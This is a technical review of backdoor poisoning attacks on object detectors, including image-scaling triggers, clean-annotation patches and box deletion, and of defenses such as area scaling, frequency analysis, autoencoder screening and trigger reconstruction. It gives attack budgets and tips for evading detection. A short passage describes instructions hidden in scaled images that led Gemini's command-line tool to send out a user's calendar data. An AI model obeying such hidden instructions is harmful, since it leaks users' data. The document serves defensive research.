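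### Tests with a real T-shirt

*TransCAB* trained detectors on 14,041 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, and varied how many were altered. To test the backdoor, volunteers wore the T-shirt in 16 videos with 10,798 frames. The videos covered six types of scene, indoors and outdoors, with different lighting, distances and viewing angles. Yellow, red and black versions of the T-shirt served as controls that should not hide anyone.

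The T-shirt was real in both the training photographs and the videos, so the attack avoids the gap between pasted and printed triggers that weakens other attacks on detectors.

The table shows how often detectors missed the wearer. The paper's poison rates of 0.14%, 0.2% and 0.5% correspond to about 20, 28 and 70 altered pictures. "Selected" means the researchers preferred pictures in which the wearer faces the camera and spread them evenly over the scenes.

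| Detector | Input size | Altered pictures | Wearer missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 416 | 20, random | 59.0 in a weak set, 94.3 in a strong one |
| YOLOv4 | 416 | 20, selected | 90.0, 94.3 and 90.8 in three sets |
| YOLOv3 | 416 | 20, first used on YOLOv4 | 86.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 512 | 20 | 95.2 |
| CenterNet | 512 | The same 20 | 36.1 |
| CenterNet | 512 | 28, random | 74.2 |
| CenterNet | 512 | 28, selected | 83.6 |
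| YOLOv4 | 512 | The same 28 selected pictures | 99.0 |
| CenterNet | 512 | 70, random | 98.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 512 | The same 70 | 98.2 |

The mAP on clean images stayed almost the same as for unpoisoned detectors, so checking it would not have revealed the backdoor.

With only 20 pictures, the choice of pictures matters a great deal. The weak set had more pictures of the wearer from behind, where the bear on the chest doesn't show. It also left out one of the six scenes and took eight pictures from another. But the strong random set was uneven too, with seven pictures from one scene, so the advice about facing the camera has better support than the advice about even coverage. The best selected set and the strong random set both scored 94.26%. If they are the same set, only two new sets tested the selection rule.

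The results on CenterNet, a one-stage detector without anchors, are weak evidence about whether the pictures transfer between detectors, because the only properties of a detector that affect an altered picture are its input size and shrinking method. The same 20 pictures were too few for CenterNet, and with 70 the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on both detectors. The abstract of *TransCAB* overstates the attack's success, claiming more than 90% on four detectors even at a poison rate of 0.14%. At that rate, CenterNet missed the wearer only 36% of the time and YOLOv3 86%.

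The percentages are less certain than 10,798 frames would normally make them, because frames from one video look much alike and the test is closer to 16 trials. With the selected sets, success on individual videos ranged from 52% to 100%. The altered pictures came from six scenes, and if the test videos were shot in the same places, success could be lower elsewhere. *TransCAB* also doesn't report how often an unpoisoned detector missed the wearer, and dark or distant scenes would cause some misses anyway. Ordinary misses can't explain most of the effect, though, because YOLOv4 still found the wearer 41% of the time after training on the weak set.

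### Reporting the wearer as a dining table

Misclassification was harder to achieve on two of the three detectors. Faster R-CNN classified the wearer as a dining table about 93% of the time after training with 20 altered pictures. YOLOv4 needed more pictures to reach 80%, and CenterNet didn't reach 80% even with 70 pictures.

*TransCAB* attributes this to the balance between positive samples, the regions treated as objects in training, and negative samples, the regions treated as background. Negative samples are far more common, especially in one-stage detectors. In the disappearance attack, the wearer counts as background, so each picture has many negative samples that contain the T-shirt, and the detector learns the backdoor from them. In the misclassification attack, the wearer has a box, and the detector learns the wrong class only from the few positive samples matched to that box. Faster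 R-CNN samples the two kinds more evenly, so the false class has more influence.

This would explain why YOLOv4 learned to miss the wearer from 20 pictures but needed more to learn the wrong class. It explains CenterNet less well, because CenterNet was also slow to learn the disappearance attack, where the imbalance should have helped. *TransCAB* didn't vary the balance within a single detector, and Faster R-CNN differs from the other two in much more than its sampling.

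### What the attacker has to know

An altered picture works only for the input size and shrinking method the attacker planned for. At another size, the software samples different pixels, so the hidden picture doesn't appear properly. *Seeing is Not Believing* reports attacks that misled commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu and others without advance knowledge of the size or method. Someone poisoning a dataset may have no such service to probe, because the detector doesn't exist yet.

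Guessing the input size and shrinking method is often enough for the attack to work. *TransCAB* lists three common input sizes for YOLOv4 (416, 512 and 608 pixels) and suggests making 20 pictures for each, or 60 in all, although it gives no results for such a mixture. Han and colleagues suggest the same approach for shrinking methods, since pictures made for the wrong method should not weaken the attack. Covering three sizes and two methods would take 120 pictures, which is under 1% of the training set in *TransCAB*. Each picture took about 30 minutes to compute on a personal computer.

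The attack is also harder to carry out through web scraping, because many sites shrink uploaded images. Shrinking would probably destroy the hidden picture before a developer collected it. A contractor who delivers the original files doesn't have this problem.

Image dimensions can also reveal the attack. A poisoned image made at five times the size of a 416-pixel input is 2,080 pixels across, while most PASCAL VOC images are around 500. Twenty such images would stand out in that dataset, but not in a collection of phone photographs.

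### Finding the altered pictures

*TransCAB* tested its pictures against *Decamouflage* (2020), a set of methods for detecting image-scaling attacks, using 34 altered and 34 normal pictures. One method shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. Another passes the picture through a filter and makes the same comparison. The last one counts bright peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns of different fineness repeat across it. Converted from percentages, the results were:

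| Method | Altered pictures missed, of 34 | Normal pictures flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, squared error, default threshold | 13 | 6 |
| Shrink and enlarge, squared error, higher threshold | 15 | 0 |
| Shrink and enlarge, structural similarity | 26 | 6 |
| Filter, either measure | 34 | 0 |
| Frequency peaks | 10 | 19 |

The comparison methods do badly because the visible and hidden pictures are the same except for one person. *TransCAB* therefore calls the detection ineffective. But the method in the second row is more useful than it looks for checking a whole dataset, because it caught 19 of 34 altered pictures, and an auditor doesn't need to find them all to learn that someone has tampered with the data. However, the researchers chose the higher threshold themselves, and 34 normal pictures are too few to show that false alarms would be rare among thousands.

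Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary pictures can have frequency peaks too, so counting them is no better than guessing. A defender who knows the input size can instead calculate where the peaks from an attack must lie. The attacker changes pixels at regular intervals, which for a 416-pixel input puts the peaks at multiples of 416 from the center of the spectrum. Checking only those places identified altered pictures with 99.9% to 100% accuracy when the hidden picture was entirely different from the visible one.

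When only a small square differed, the better of their two frequency methods was 89.8% accurate, while the older methods were all close to chance (50%). With about 1% false alarms, that means it detected roughly 81% of the altered pictures. At the same rates on the *TransCAB* training set, it would detect about 16 of 20 altered pictures and wrongly flag about 150 normal ones, few enough to check by hand. Nobody seems to have tried this, but detection should be easier there because a hidden person covers more of a picture than the small square did.

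An attacker who knows about the frequency methods can evade them. Quiring and colleagues recommend combining frequency methods with ones that work directly on the pixels, which they found held up better against such an attacker but missed more small changes.

A developer can also find the poisoned pictures by inspecting them after they are shrunk. If the training software saves each shrunken copy with the boxes drawn on it, the person in the T-shirt is plainly visible without a box. Han and colleagues consider this check unlikely in practice because shrinking is usually part of an automatic training program and annotators check the original files, but a developer who controls the program can save the copies.

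### Preventing the hidden picture from appearing

*TransCAB* suggests two simple precautions. The first is to train at an unusual input size, so that the attacker's guess is wrong. The second is to shrink each picture to a random intermediate size and then to the input size, provided the intermediate width and height aren't whole multiples of the final ones. The paper reports that the second precaution completely disrupted the attack.

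Detector training often includes random changes in scale and aspect ratio to make the network more robust. *TransCAB* used them too, but they must have come after the shrinking step, because a random resize beforehand should have stopped the attack.

A more direct fix is to use a method that doesn't ignore pixels, such as area scaling, which averages every pixel in each block. In the ten-pixel row, area scaling gives 100 and 102 instead of 20 and 30, so the result still looks like road. Averaging over a 5 × 5 block with only one dark pixel gives 116. Pillow, another imaging library, combines more pixels as the picture shrinks further, except in its simplest method, which copies the nearest pixel.

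In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring and colleagues showed attack pictures to 36 people. The viewers missed most of the pictures hidden using OpenCV's methods once the large picture was more than five times the size of the small one, but they always noticed those hidden using Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attacker could still make the intended picture appear after shrinking with Pillow, but had to change so many pixels that the attack was visible in the large picture. Attacks designed for area scaling overwrote much of the large picture.

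Both remedies have drawbacks. Area scaling can blur details that a detector needs, and traces of the hidden picture remain as noise. Quiring and colleagues therefore propose a filter that replaces each sampled pixel with the median of its neighbors, leaving out other sampled pixels. On a classifier, the filter restored the correct answer for at least 99.6% of attack pictures and barely affected normal ones. Filtering takes longer than ordinary shrinking, but much less time than running the network.

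Han and colleagues report the opposite result for median filtering. In their example, the traffic cones were still visible afterward. They show a restored image but don't report a success rate, so we can't tell how often the filter would fail. The hidden road may also have been harder to recover because they shrank their images by small factors, which leaves fewer untouched pixels for rebuilding the original.

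### Do current training programs still use vulnerable methods?

Some training code resizes images in a way that an attack could exploit, including a popular package for YOLO models. In November 2026, Ultralytics' training code still shrank each picture by default to 640 pixels on its longer side, using OpenCV's bilinear method. It applied random changes only after resizing, which would be too late to disrupt an attack. Ultralytics' *GPU-Accelerated Preprocessing with NVIDIA DALI*, a guide that uses the newer YOLO26, confirms that this method applies no antialiasing, the smoothing that would let more of the original pixels affect the resized image. A phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 6.25, so at most about 10% of its pixels affect the result.

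*Resize* in Albumentations, a library that prepares training images, also uses OpenCV's bilinear method by default, though it has an option for area scaling when shrinking. PyTorch's *Resize* is safer because it has applied antialiasing by default since version 0.17 of its image library, and it always does so for images loaded through Pillow when the scaling is bilinear or bicubic. Whether a detector is exposed can therefore depend on which library its developer used.

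These defaults leave the weakness in place, but nobody appears to have tested whether *TransCAB* would succeed on a current detector. The defaults matter less for some datasets, such as COCO. Its images are at most 640 pixels on the longer side, so a program with a 640-pixel input doesn't shrink them, although an attacker could add larger ones.

Attacks on other kinds of AI system show that the underlying problem persists. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) hid written instructions in pictures and used them to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send out a user's calendar data. Fixed input sizes are less common in newer models, but the software around a model may still shrink pictures. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload sizes and showing users the picture the model receives, rather than just looking for the least vulnerable shrinking method.

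The Ultralytics code makes a version of this advice easy to follow for training data, because it skips the shrinking step for any image whose longer side already matches the input size. A developer can therefore shrink the whole dataset once with area scaling, check the boxes on the small copies and train on those, so the network starts from the same images that people inspected.

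## Do these attacks need more poisoned images than label-changing attacks?

In image classification, attackers who keep the labels correct usually have to poison more of the training set, and they still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 by putting the same triggers on 25 of the 50,000 training images, once with false labels and once with correct ones. A small patch succeeded 88% of the time with false labels and 2.6% with correct ones. For a pattern blended into the whole image, the figures were 78% and 1.4%.

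When the labels are correct, the model can learn to predict them from the object's natural features instead of the trigger. If the attacker labels a picture of a truck "bird", the trigger is the only feature that helps predict the label.

For detectors, the published figures point in different directions, and the studies don't all count poison in the same way.

### Exceptions among image classifiers

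A well-designed trigger can compensate for leaving the labels correct. Narcissus, the optimized pattern of Zeng and colleagues, reached a 97% attack success rate with the same 25 images, or 0.05% of the training set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it reached 86% with 50 of the 100,000 training images poisoned, while both label-changing attacks stayed below 0.5%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, got a similar result without optimizing anything. Their trigger makes neighboring pixels alternately a little brighter and a little darker. This pattern stands out because neighboring pixels in natural pictures tend to have similar brightness. With 20 correctly labeled poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, and with a single image 74.4%. Unpoisoned networks gave the attacker's answer at most 5.2% of the time, so most of this effect came from the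 poisoned images.

A poisoning rate that is low across a whole dataset can be much higher within one class. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images, which was 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 59% when they poisoned 460 images instead.

The exceptions may also be less reliable than their reported results suggest. When Yang and colleagues retested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with its published settings, it succeeded only 50% of the time with 500 images, 20 times the 25 used in the original test. They were promoting a rival attack and normally used a different target class, so the retest doesn't show that the original figure was wrong, only that the number of images means little without the rest of the setup.

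Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their pattern might not carry over to detectors. If software halves an image's size by averaging each block of four pixels, the pattern's bright and dark pixels cancel out.

### Images, objects or triggers?

The poison rate in a detector study can measure different things. Cheng et al. and Chan et al. count altered images, but one altered image may contain many triggers. Align's disappearance attack puts five triggers in each altered image, and the disappearance attack in *BadDet* puts one on every person in the image.

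Luo and colleagues define their dataset as a collection of annotated objects, so their rate of 5% appears to mean 5% of objects, which is also how Dunnett and colleagues read it. COCO has about 826,000 objects, or about seven per image, so 5% is about 41,000 triggers. If every image had exactly seven objects and Luo and colleagues picked objects at random, 30% of the images would contain at least one trigger. The true share is lower because some images are far more crowded than others. Someone checking 200 random images could find as many as 60 poisoned ones, compared with about ten if the rate were 5% of images.

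The table converts the published poisoning rates to numbers of poisoned images. The *BadDet* rows assume the 118,000 COCO training images that Cheng and colleagues used and show the range across Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

| Attack | Published rate | Altered images | Triggers | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes correct** | | | | |
| Align disappearance, YOLOv3 | 5% of images | 5,900 | 29,500 | 92.6 |
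| Align disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 100% of images | 118,000 | 590,000 | 77.0 |
| Align disappearance, DETR | 100% of images | 118,000 | 590,000 | 50.7 |
| Align generation, YOLOv3 | 0.16% of images | 190 | About 200 | 99.1 |
| Mirage misclassification, PointPillars | 0.5% of scans | 16 scans | 16 | 73 |
| **Boxes correct until resizing** | | | | |
| TransCAB disappearance, YOLOv4 | 0.14% of images | 20 | 20 | 59–95 |
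| **Boxes changed** | | | | |
| BadDet generation | 10% of images | 11,800 | 11,800 | 95–96 |
| BadDet regional misclassification | 30% of images | 35,400 | One per object outside the target class | 59–63 |
| BadDet global misclassification | 30% of images | 35,400 | 35,400 | 47–49 |
| BadDet disappearance | 20% of images | 23,600 | One per person | 57–80 |
| Zero-size boxes | 5% of objects | Up to 36,000 | About 41,000 | Not reported |

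The three smallest counts in the table all belong to attacks whose boxes pass inspection, but correct boxes may not be the reason, because each of these attacks has another advantage. Align's generation attack marks every object of a rare class, Mirage uses a trigger designed to look like a car to a detector, and TransCAB trains the network on a false label that only appears after resizing. The researchers chose the other counts, and smaller ones might have worked as well.

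Luo and colleagues didn't report a success rate for zero-size boxes, only how far accuracy fell on images full of triggers. For Faster R-CNN, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 55.3 for the clean detector and 20.1 for the poisoned one. That drop can't be converted into a share of hidden objects. When Dunnett and colleagues retested the attack on Faster R-CNN, only 44% of the triggered objects disappeared, even though mAP on triggered images fell to 3.75, which would suggest near-total success. On FCOS, 29% disappeared and the mAP was 4.89.

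### How much poison does Align need?

Cheng and colleagues varied the poison rate for one attack on one detector, disappearance on YOLOv3. Each poisoned image held five triggers.

| Poison rate | Altered images | Triggers | Attack success (%) | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,180 | 5,900 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| 5% | 5,900 | 29,500 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| 10% | 11,800 | 59,000 | 93.5 | 43.6 |
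| 20% | 23,600 | 118,000 | 91.9 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 59,000 | 295,000 | 93.1 | 43.5 |
| 100% | 118,000 | 590,000 | 99.5 | 43.5 |

Most of the gain comes somewhere between 1% and 5%, but Cheng and colleagues tested no rates in between. Increasing the rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, made no visible difference. The small ups and downs in that range suggest that results vary by a point or two from run to run. Clean accuracy doesn't follow the poison rate either, so an attacker who used more poisoned images than necessary would not be exposed by a lower mAP.

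The total number of triggers seems to matter less than how many images they are spread over. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues put one trigger in every training image, which also makes 118,000 triggers, and 99.3% of objects disappeared. With the same number of triggers in only 20% of the images, 91.9% disappeared. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is several times the variation elsewhere in the table. The number of altered images therefore seems a better measure for comparing attacks, and altered images are also what an auditor has a chance of finding.

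In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues report more than 92% success at a poison rate of only 5%. That figure is for the disappearance attack on YOLOv3. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, they poisoned every image and give no results at lower rates, so their work doesn't show whether 5% would be enough for those detectors. An attacker who can only post pictures online could hardly poison 5% of the training images, let alone all of them.

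### Two studies on the same two detectors

Cheng and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on COCO, which allows a rough comparison of their disappearance attacks. On YOLOv3, Align hid 92.6% of objects with 5,900 altered images, while the label-changing attack hid 57.4% of people with about 23,600. On Faster R-CNN, the label-changing attack did better, hiding 80.0% with about 23,600 images, while Align needed all 118,000 to hide 77.0%.

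The testing rules favored Align. Cheng and colleagues tested it only on large objects that the detector had already found without the trigger. Chan and colleagues calculated their success rate over all the people in the test set, apparently including small ones and ones the detector had never found, who can't disappear. Their trigger was also half transparent and sat in the corner of the box instead of at the center. With fairer rules, Align's lead on YOLOv3 would shrink, and Align would probably fall further behind on Faster R-CNN.

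Deleting boxes also has its own data requirement. Chan and colleagues repeated their attacks with "sheep" as the target, a less common class than "person". Marking sheep altered only about 1% of the roughly 16,000 images in their PASCAL VOC training set, and the disappearance attack hid 37.2% of the sheep. They conclude that the attack needs more objects of the target class. Align, which uses the background, doesn't have this limit.

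For generation, the comparison looks much better for the clean-annotation attack. With about 190 altered images, Align succeeded 99.1% of the time on YOLOv3 and 91.9% on Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues used about 60 times as many images and succeeded 95.8% and 95.4% of the time. The tests again differ, though. Align's trigger was an opaque patch 30 pixels wide, and any nearby box of the right class counted as a success. Chan and colleagues used a half-transparent patch 9 pixels wide and required a high-confidence box with the intended size and position.

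The target class makes a bigger difference. Chan and colleagues produced false detections of people, and because they could draw a false box around any trigger, they didn't have to alter the real people in the dataset. Their attack worked equally well for sheep, with a 98.7% success rate. To produce the same false detections of people, Align would have to mark the real people, altering about 64,000 COCO images, more than five times as many as Chan and colleagues used.

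### The side-by-side comparison on COCO

Dunnett and colleagues tested several disappearance attacks under the same rules, with triggers scaled to the object. The table shows attack success rates, with mAP on clean images in parentheses. Unpoisoned detectors had mAPs of 39.2 (FCOS), 37.0 (Faster R-CNN) and 50.4 (DINO).

| Attack | Boxes | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align, random trigger sizes | Correct | 55.2 (35.5) | 61.9 (35.1) | 79.9 (38.5) |
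| Deleted boxes | Changed | 35.1 (37.3) | 39.7 (36.6) | 97.4 (38.0) |
| Zero-size boxes | Changed | 28.7 (37.6) | 44.4 (20.4) | 97.9 (41.6) |
| BadDet+ | Changed loss | 97.0 (38.0) | 98.5 (36.1) | 97.6 (44.4) |

On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the attack that left every box correct hid a larger share of objects than the attack that deleted boxes, by over 20 percentage points. It also lowered clean accuracy somewhat more. On DINO, the box-deleting attack hid the larger share, by 17 points, and both attacks lowered clean mAP by about 12 points.

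Dunnett and colleagues never state the poison rate they used for Align, so we can't conclude that correct boxes leave the attacker no worse off on two of the three detectors. They say they took each attack's default from the original paper, but Cheng and colleagues had two defaults for disappearance, 10% and 100%. The first would mean 11,800 altered images and the second ten times as many. FCOS wasn't in the original study, so it has no default.

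The poisoning rate for the label-changing attacks is uncertain too. Dunnett and colleagues say that Luo and colleagues originally reported 25%, but Luo and colleagues' paper gives 5%. If the retest used 25%, it put triggers on up to about 200,000 objects, leaving out those too small to carry one. Align, with five triggers per image, could have used either 59,000 or 590,000 in total. Because the paper doesn't make clear which attack used more triggers, the table's ranking doesn't show which is more efficient.

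BadDet+ has a known poisoning rate of 50%, with one triggered object per image. Its attacker controls the training process as well as the data, so its high scores are weak evidence of how much changing labels helps.

### Does more poison rescue the label-changing attacks?

Dunnett and colleagues also varied the poison rate up to 100% for every attack except Align, using photographs of traffic signs with triggers at random positions. Raising the rate helped the attacks that shrink boxes to zero size or delete them to hide more signs, but it lowered clean accuracy, and neither attack came close to BadDet+ at any rate. Luo and colleagues saw the same trade-off on COCO. Morphing, the attack by Doan and colleagues that inserts extra objects into scenes, barely improved at higher rates. BadDet+ improved steadily up to a rate of about 30%.

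Dunnett and colleagues poisoned up to 100% of their training data, but the whole set had only around 2,500 images, judging by another test in which they describe 50 images as about 2% of it. Poisoning all of them gives fewer altered images than Align used at 5% of COCO. Attacks that failed on this set might do better on a larger one at the same rate. But a shortage of images can't explain all the failures, because deleting boxes also did poorly on FCOS and Faster R-CNN with the much larger COCO dataset.

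Misclassification attacks can add a box with the attacker's class without removing the box with the original class. On COCO, changing the labels of triggered objects made all three detectors report the attacker's class more than 99% of the time, but they still reported the original class for 76% of the objects on FCOS, 45% on Faster R-CNN and 58% on DINO. In the traffic-sign test, poisoning more images reduced these double reports on DINO and YOLOv5, but some remained on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even when every image was poisoned.

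Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to how detectors match predictions to objects during training. They argue that DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, so a false label has its full effect on that prediction. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping predictions to the same object, which spreads the effect and lets one of them keep the original class. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results but not the COCO results, where DINO kept the original class more often than Faster R-CNN did.

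Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable, and that making objects disappear requires control of training. "Unreliable" is fair if it means that an attacker who doesn't know the detector can't count on success, but it is too strong as a claim about every detector. With triggers in fixed positions, deleting boxes hid 94% of traffic signs from DINO and lowered its mAP by only 3 points. The conclusion is also weak evidence about clean-annotation attacks, because the test of higher poison rates didn't include one.

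### The answer for each kind of attack

For object generation, an attacker who keeps the boxes correct doesn't need more poisoned images if the target class is rare and the attacker can mark every example of it. About 190 images were enough, the smallest number in any of the camera tests where the boxes stayed correct throughout. For a common class such as "person", the attacker would probably need far more images than someone who can add false boxes, though nobody has tested this.

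For object disappearance, whether clean-annotation attacks need more poisoned images seems to depend on the detector. Align seems to need few on YOLOv3 but many on Faster R-CNN, and DINO learns much better from deleted boxes than from triggers in the background. TransCAB used 20 images, which suggests that very few may be enough when the network trains directly on a triggered person without a box. An attacker who deleted the box openly might therefore need equally few.

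For misclassification, there is no camera-based clean-annotation attack to compare with label-changing attacks. Parsons and Li poisoned 16 laser scans, but their trigger may also fool an unpoisoned detector, and they compared it with another correctly labeled trigger rather than a label-changing attack. The classifier results suggest that a clean-annotation attack would need many poisoned images unless the attacker optimizes the trigger, because the network has to learn to ignore what the object really is.

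### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give both kinds of attack the same number of altered images and change as little else as possible. For disappearance, researchers would make two versions of the same set of COCO images. In one, they would add a trigger to the background of each image and keep all the boxes. In the other, they would put the same trigger on an object and delete that object's box. Each image would have one trigger, and its size would vary in the same way in both versions, since a mismatch in size weakened Align in the retest.

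They would then train the same detectors from the same starting weights at several budgets, such as 200, 1,200, 5,900 and 23,600 images. They would test every detector on the same triggered objects, leave out any that the detector misses without a trigger, and report the loss in clean accuracy. Each budget needs several runs with different images, because TransCAB's success with 20 images ranged from 59% to over 90% depending on which images the researchers picked. With three detectors, four budgets, two attacks and three runs of each combination, they would need 72 training runs.

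The useful result would be the number of poisoned images each attack needs to hide, say, half the objects while lowering mAP by less than one point. If deleting boxes takes 600 images and background triggers take 6,000, keeping the boxes correct requires ten times as many poisoned images on that detector. A similar test for generation attacks would compare triggers on real objects with triggers in false boxes, once for hair dryers and once for people.

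None of these papers reports this experiment on detectors. Cheng and colleagues varied the poisoning budget only for Align, while Dunnett and colleagues varied it for all their attacks except Align. The closest match is a CIFAR-10 test on classifiers, in which Zeng and colleagues kept the trigger and the 25-image budget fixed and changed whether the labels were true.

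## What can find or remove the backdoor when every box is correct?

Checking the boxes against the images won't reveal a clean-annotation attack, so a defender needs other evidence. That evidence may be in the images before training, in the trained detector, or in how the detector responds to a suspicious image during use. Researchers have tested most of the defenses below only on label-changing attacks, so we can largely only infer from how each defense works whether it would stop Align or a similar attack.

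### What the images can give away

Align places its trigger according to a rule, which leaves a pattern across the dataset. In the disappearance attack, the same small patch appears in thousands of images but never inside a box. If boxes cover a third of a typical image, a patch placed at random would have only a 0.03% chance of falling outside them in 20 images in a row. In the generation attack, the patch lies inside every box of one class and nowhere else.

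A dataset owner could therefore search for small regions that recur across images, then check where they lie relative to the boxes. This idea follows from Align's design but appears to be untested. Harmless features can also recur in consistent positions, such as road markings outside boxes and bicycle wheels inside them, so a person would have to review the matches. A trigger would be much harder to match if it were faint, varied in size, or were a real object such as the T-shirt in *TransCAB*.

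Inspecting the images one by one may not be enough to find the poisoned ones. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks on image classifiers. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with altered pixels but correct labels. Those alterations were subtler than Align's patches at full strength.

### Screening images with an autoencoder

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) screens images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary content well but unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error at every pixel of a 320 × 320 image, averages it over each 25 × 25-pixel window, and takes the highest average as the image's score. It flags the image if that score is unusually high compared with the errors in known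 clean images.

The method needs no labels and no access to the detector. Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on COCO. Training it instead on their own images of military and civilian vehicles didn't improve the results on those images. The method's AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on PASCAL VOC and 0.941 on the vehicle images. PAD, an existing method that looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, had AUROCs of 0.633, 0.725 and 0.902.

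These tests were designed around the global misclassification attack from *BadDet*, which changes labels. But AutoDetect does not use the labels, and the test images had a colorful patch at a random spot, much like Align's. The patch's name suggests that it comes from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the paper where Cheng and colleagues got their noise pattern. AutoDetect should therefore find many of Align's images, though this is an inference.

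Two differences could make Align's triggers harder to find. Shrinking a COCO photograph from 640 to 320 pixels reduces a 30-pixel trigger to 15 pixels. The trigger then fills only 36% of a window, so the surrounding scene dilutes the error. An autoencoder can also easily rebuild a plain blue square like the one Dunnett and colleagues used.

Finding evidence that a dataset was poisoned is easier than removing every poisoned image. If the scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.965 means a screen could catch 90% of the poisoned images while flagging 10% of the clean ones. With 5,900 poisoned images in COCO, it would catch about 5,300 and wrongly flag about 11,200. A stricter cutoff with 1% false alarms would catch only 59% and leave about 2,400 poisoned images. Align still hid 43.9% of objects on YOLOv3 with half that many poisoned images.

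For the generation attack, the owner could count flags by class. The same screen would flag about 170 of the 190 poisoned hair-dryer images. These would be hard to notice among the nearly 12,000 flagged images, but a class with 90% of its images flagged would stand out.

Liezenga and colleagues suggest a cutoff at or above the 95th percentile of the autoencoder's window errors, but each image has room for 144 non-overlapping windows, so the highest error in a clean image may often exceed that. A cutoff based on the highest error in each clean image would be safer. The owner should train the autoencoder on trusted images, because a poisoned dataset would contain the trigger thousands of times and the autoencoder might learn to rebuild it.

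### Why filters made for classifiers fit badly

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two of the many filters for image classifiers' training data, look for images that produce unusual features in the network. Parsons and Li give three reasons why such filters would work poorly against Mirage, their attack on laser-scan detectors. First, the labels match the objects, so a filter has no mislabeled objects to find. Second, the trigger takes up a small part of a busy scene, so ordinary content dilutes its effect on the features. Third, a classifier has one label and one list of features per image, whereas a detector returns a varying number of boxes, so it isn't clear what the filter should compare.

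They didn't test any filters. Comparing individual boxes instead of whole scenes would partly solve the third problem, but it wouldn't help much against Align. In the disappearance attack, all the triggers lie outside the boxes, so the filter would have to compare patches of background too. In the generation attack, every hair dryer has a trigger, so a filter that splits a class into normal and unusual examples would have no normal hair dryers to compare with.

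Anti-backdoor learning looks for training examples that the network learns unusually fast. This should also fail against the disappearance attack, because detectors learn most background quickly whether or not it contains a trigger.

*SAGE* may be easier to adapt. It starts from a small set of expert-verified images, some clean and some poisoned, and flags other images that resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 correctly labeled poisoned images in attacks aimed at a single test picture, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Its tests also covered backdoors, including Narcissus, but only in classifiers. An owner who had found one of Align's patches could try the same idea on small crops from the rest of the dataset.

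The verified images must all be clean. *SAGE* cites a test in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another filter perform worse than random guessing.

An owner could search laser scans for the trigger's physical signature. The device proposed in Mirage uses reflective sheeting, which produces extremely bright returns. But Parsons and Li point out that traffic signs do too, so a simple brightness cutoff would raise too many false alarms.

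### Rebuilding the trigger from the trained detector

A developer who receives only a finished detector can scan it for a backdoor. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, a different group from the one behind Align, search for a small patch that makes the detector misbehave. Their program, also called ODSCAN, needs the detector's internal weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. It works in three steps:

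1. It pastes random patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain the most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of original and new class, treating background as a class so that it can also cover disappearance and generation.
2. For each pair, it adjusts the patch's colors and outline until the detector changes its answer.
3. It reports a backdoor if the patch succeeds at least 60% of the time with a confidence of at least 0.8. The confidence test is needed because some patches also fool clean detectors.

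A detector produces thousands of candidate boxes, and most of them have nothing to do with the backdoor. After a short warm-up, ODSCAN therefore minimizes

Σ wᵢ pᵢ (−log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the new class in candidate box i. When the original class is a real object, wᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap it well and −1 for the rest. The extra factor pᵢ makes the search concentrate on boxes that are already starting to change. A box at 10% has 100 times the weight of one at 0.1%.

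In tests on SSD (a one-stage detector), Faster R-CNN and DETR, ODSCAN correctly classified 94.7% of models as backdoored or clean, compared with at most 62% for methods adapted from image classification. It caught 95.4% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the clean ones. It also did well on YOLOv3 in a smaller test, and on "clean-image" backdoors, where the attacker changes only the labels. None of these tests used a clean-annotation attack.

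Correct boxes shouldn't matter much to ODSCAN, because it examines the trained detector's behavior without seeing the training data. Align's trigger also suits ODSCAN's search, since it is a small patch placed directly on the object. But the 60% cutoff could be a problem, because Align hid only 50.7% of objects from DETR. Even a perfect copy of its trigger would have missed the cutoff, unless ODSCAN found a patch that worked better than the original.

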